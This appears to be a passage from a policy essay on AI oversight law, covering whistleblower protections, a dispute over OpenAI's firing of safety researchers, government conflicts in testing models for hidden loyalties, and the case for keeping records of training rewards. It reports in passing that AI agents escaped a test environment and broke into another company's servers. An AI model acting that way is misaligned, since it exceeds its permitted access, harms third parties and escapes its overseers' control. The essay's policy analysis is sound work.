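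New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but DLA Piper notes that the June draft of the Great American AI Act included protections for them. In Europe, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An engineer there who reported a system that broke the ban on manipulation should therefore have protection, even if the system had caused no deaths or billion-euro losses.

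OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026 shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a thorough investigation "found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

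The researchers gave a different account in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

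Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also fear that the company's communication about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

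Both accounts could be partly right. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI has not published details of what they shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether the material was dangerous to release or merely embarrassing.

The case also shows a weakness in SB 53. The law protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues who can deal with the problem, but it does not list outside evaluators. As companies hire auditors, more employees will have to decide how frankly to answer an auditor's questions, and those who decide wrongly may have little protection. A simple fix would be to treat honest answers to an appointed auditor as protected reports. The auditor's contract could still require confidentiality.

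### When the inspector has an interest

Giving these powers to a government creates a conflict of interest, because the government also buys AI and could benefit from a model that favoured it. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes this argument about the US executive branch. All the institutions now in a position to evaluate frontier models for the government belong to that branch, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to check whether it favours the president or another senior official.

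The same branch has considerable power over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. The Commerce Department decides on export licences for advanced chips, the Justice Department and the FTC enforce competition law, and security approvals determine which products agencies can buy.

FAI uses an example from the pandemic to show how officials might use such power. The Biden White House pressed social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation, while officials talked publicly about changing the companies' legal protections. Two courts found this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

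Officials might not need to apply pressure, because a company that depends on a regulator learns to guess what the regulator would like. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in a later version of the essay, suggest that a developer might bias its own model if it expected faster approval or a better chance at a contract. In reinforcement learning, this could take only a slight change to the raters' instructions.

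State laws do little about this problem. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

Secrecy makes the conflict harder to assess. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration would share its method for vetting new models only with selected companies. In September, ARI (2026) published a coalition letter urging President Trump to release the method. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding what the government tests for or what happens to a model that fails.

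FAI proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office, which already audits federal agencies, or a new body with similar protection from the president. Dillingham and colleagues suggest another congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use and would check that they are loyal to the law rather than to any official.

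This proposal is sensible, but when one party controls both Congress and the White House, its leaders may not want to find out that a model is loyal to their own president. A body with fixed terms, members from both parties and a duty to publish its results would be harder to capture. It would also need access to model weights and training data.

FAI makes that last point itself, and it weakens FAI's other suggestion, that independent researchers start testing commercial models now, because most of these researchers have only black-box access. Their tests could still catch crude loyalties, and FAI is probably right that once companies were used to letting evaluators in, shutting them out would attract more attention. An honest developer might also welcome the tests, because if an official wanted a loyalty planted, the developer could reply that someone would find it.

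### The case against heavy rules

Developers have reasonable objections to disclosing their rewards. Designing a reward takes expensive experiments, and a competitor could copy the result. Publishing it could also help people who plant material on the web to manipulate chatbots, by giving them a better idea of what the models favour. California and New York let companies redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years. A similar compromise might work for rewards, with developers showing the reward to an inspector and publishing a summary.

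Cost is a weaker objection for large companies than for small ones. A $2 million audit would be 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 20% for one that takes in $10 million. The state laws avoid this problem by applying their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But this also exempts a small companion app that rewards its chatbot for keeping lonely people online, and a political consultancy that trains an open model to persuade. Rules based on what a product does, like California's law on companion chatbots, fit these cases better than rules based on a developer's size.

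Vague definitions are a more serious difficulty. Philosophers still disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, and governments disagree about more basic terms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's rules, finds that differences over definitions and scope have held up legislation before. A company facing a large fine for "manipulation" might stop its chatbot from urging people to do anything, even see a doctor. The EU's condition about significant harm reduces that risk but permits a great deal of minor manipulation.

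Rules can also come too early. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting quickly may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed. If lawmakers had passed a law in 2024 to stop models from misleading raters, they might have relied on the results of Wen and colleagues, whose reading experiment turned out to have a serious flaw.

The most important objection to rules against political manipulation is that they could give the state control over speech. A government would have a stake in deciding which answers were manipulative, just as it would in deciding which were neutral. Officials could abuse even a power to inspect by demanding training records only from companies whose chatbots gave answers they disliked.

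These objections apply much more strongly to rules about what a chatbot may say than to a duty to keep records. A law could require a large developer to keep a dated record of each signal in its reward, the weight on it, the instructions to raters and the measures used to choose between versions. It could also let an inspector outside the executive branch read the records on a fixed schedule, which would make it practical to enforce a ban on false statements about training. Developers must already specify most of this information to train a model, so the extra cost should be modest. The law would still permit a developer to reward flattery or a political line, as long as the developer did not lie about doing so.
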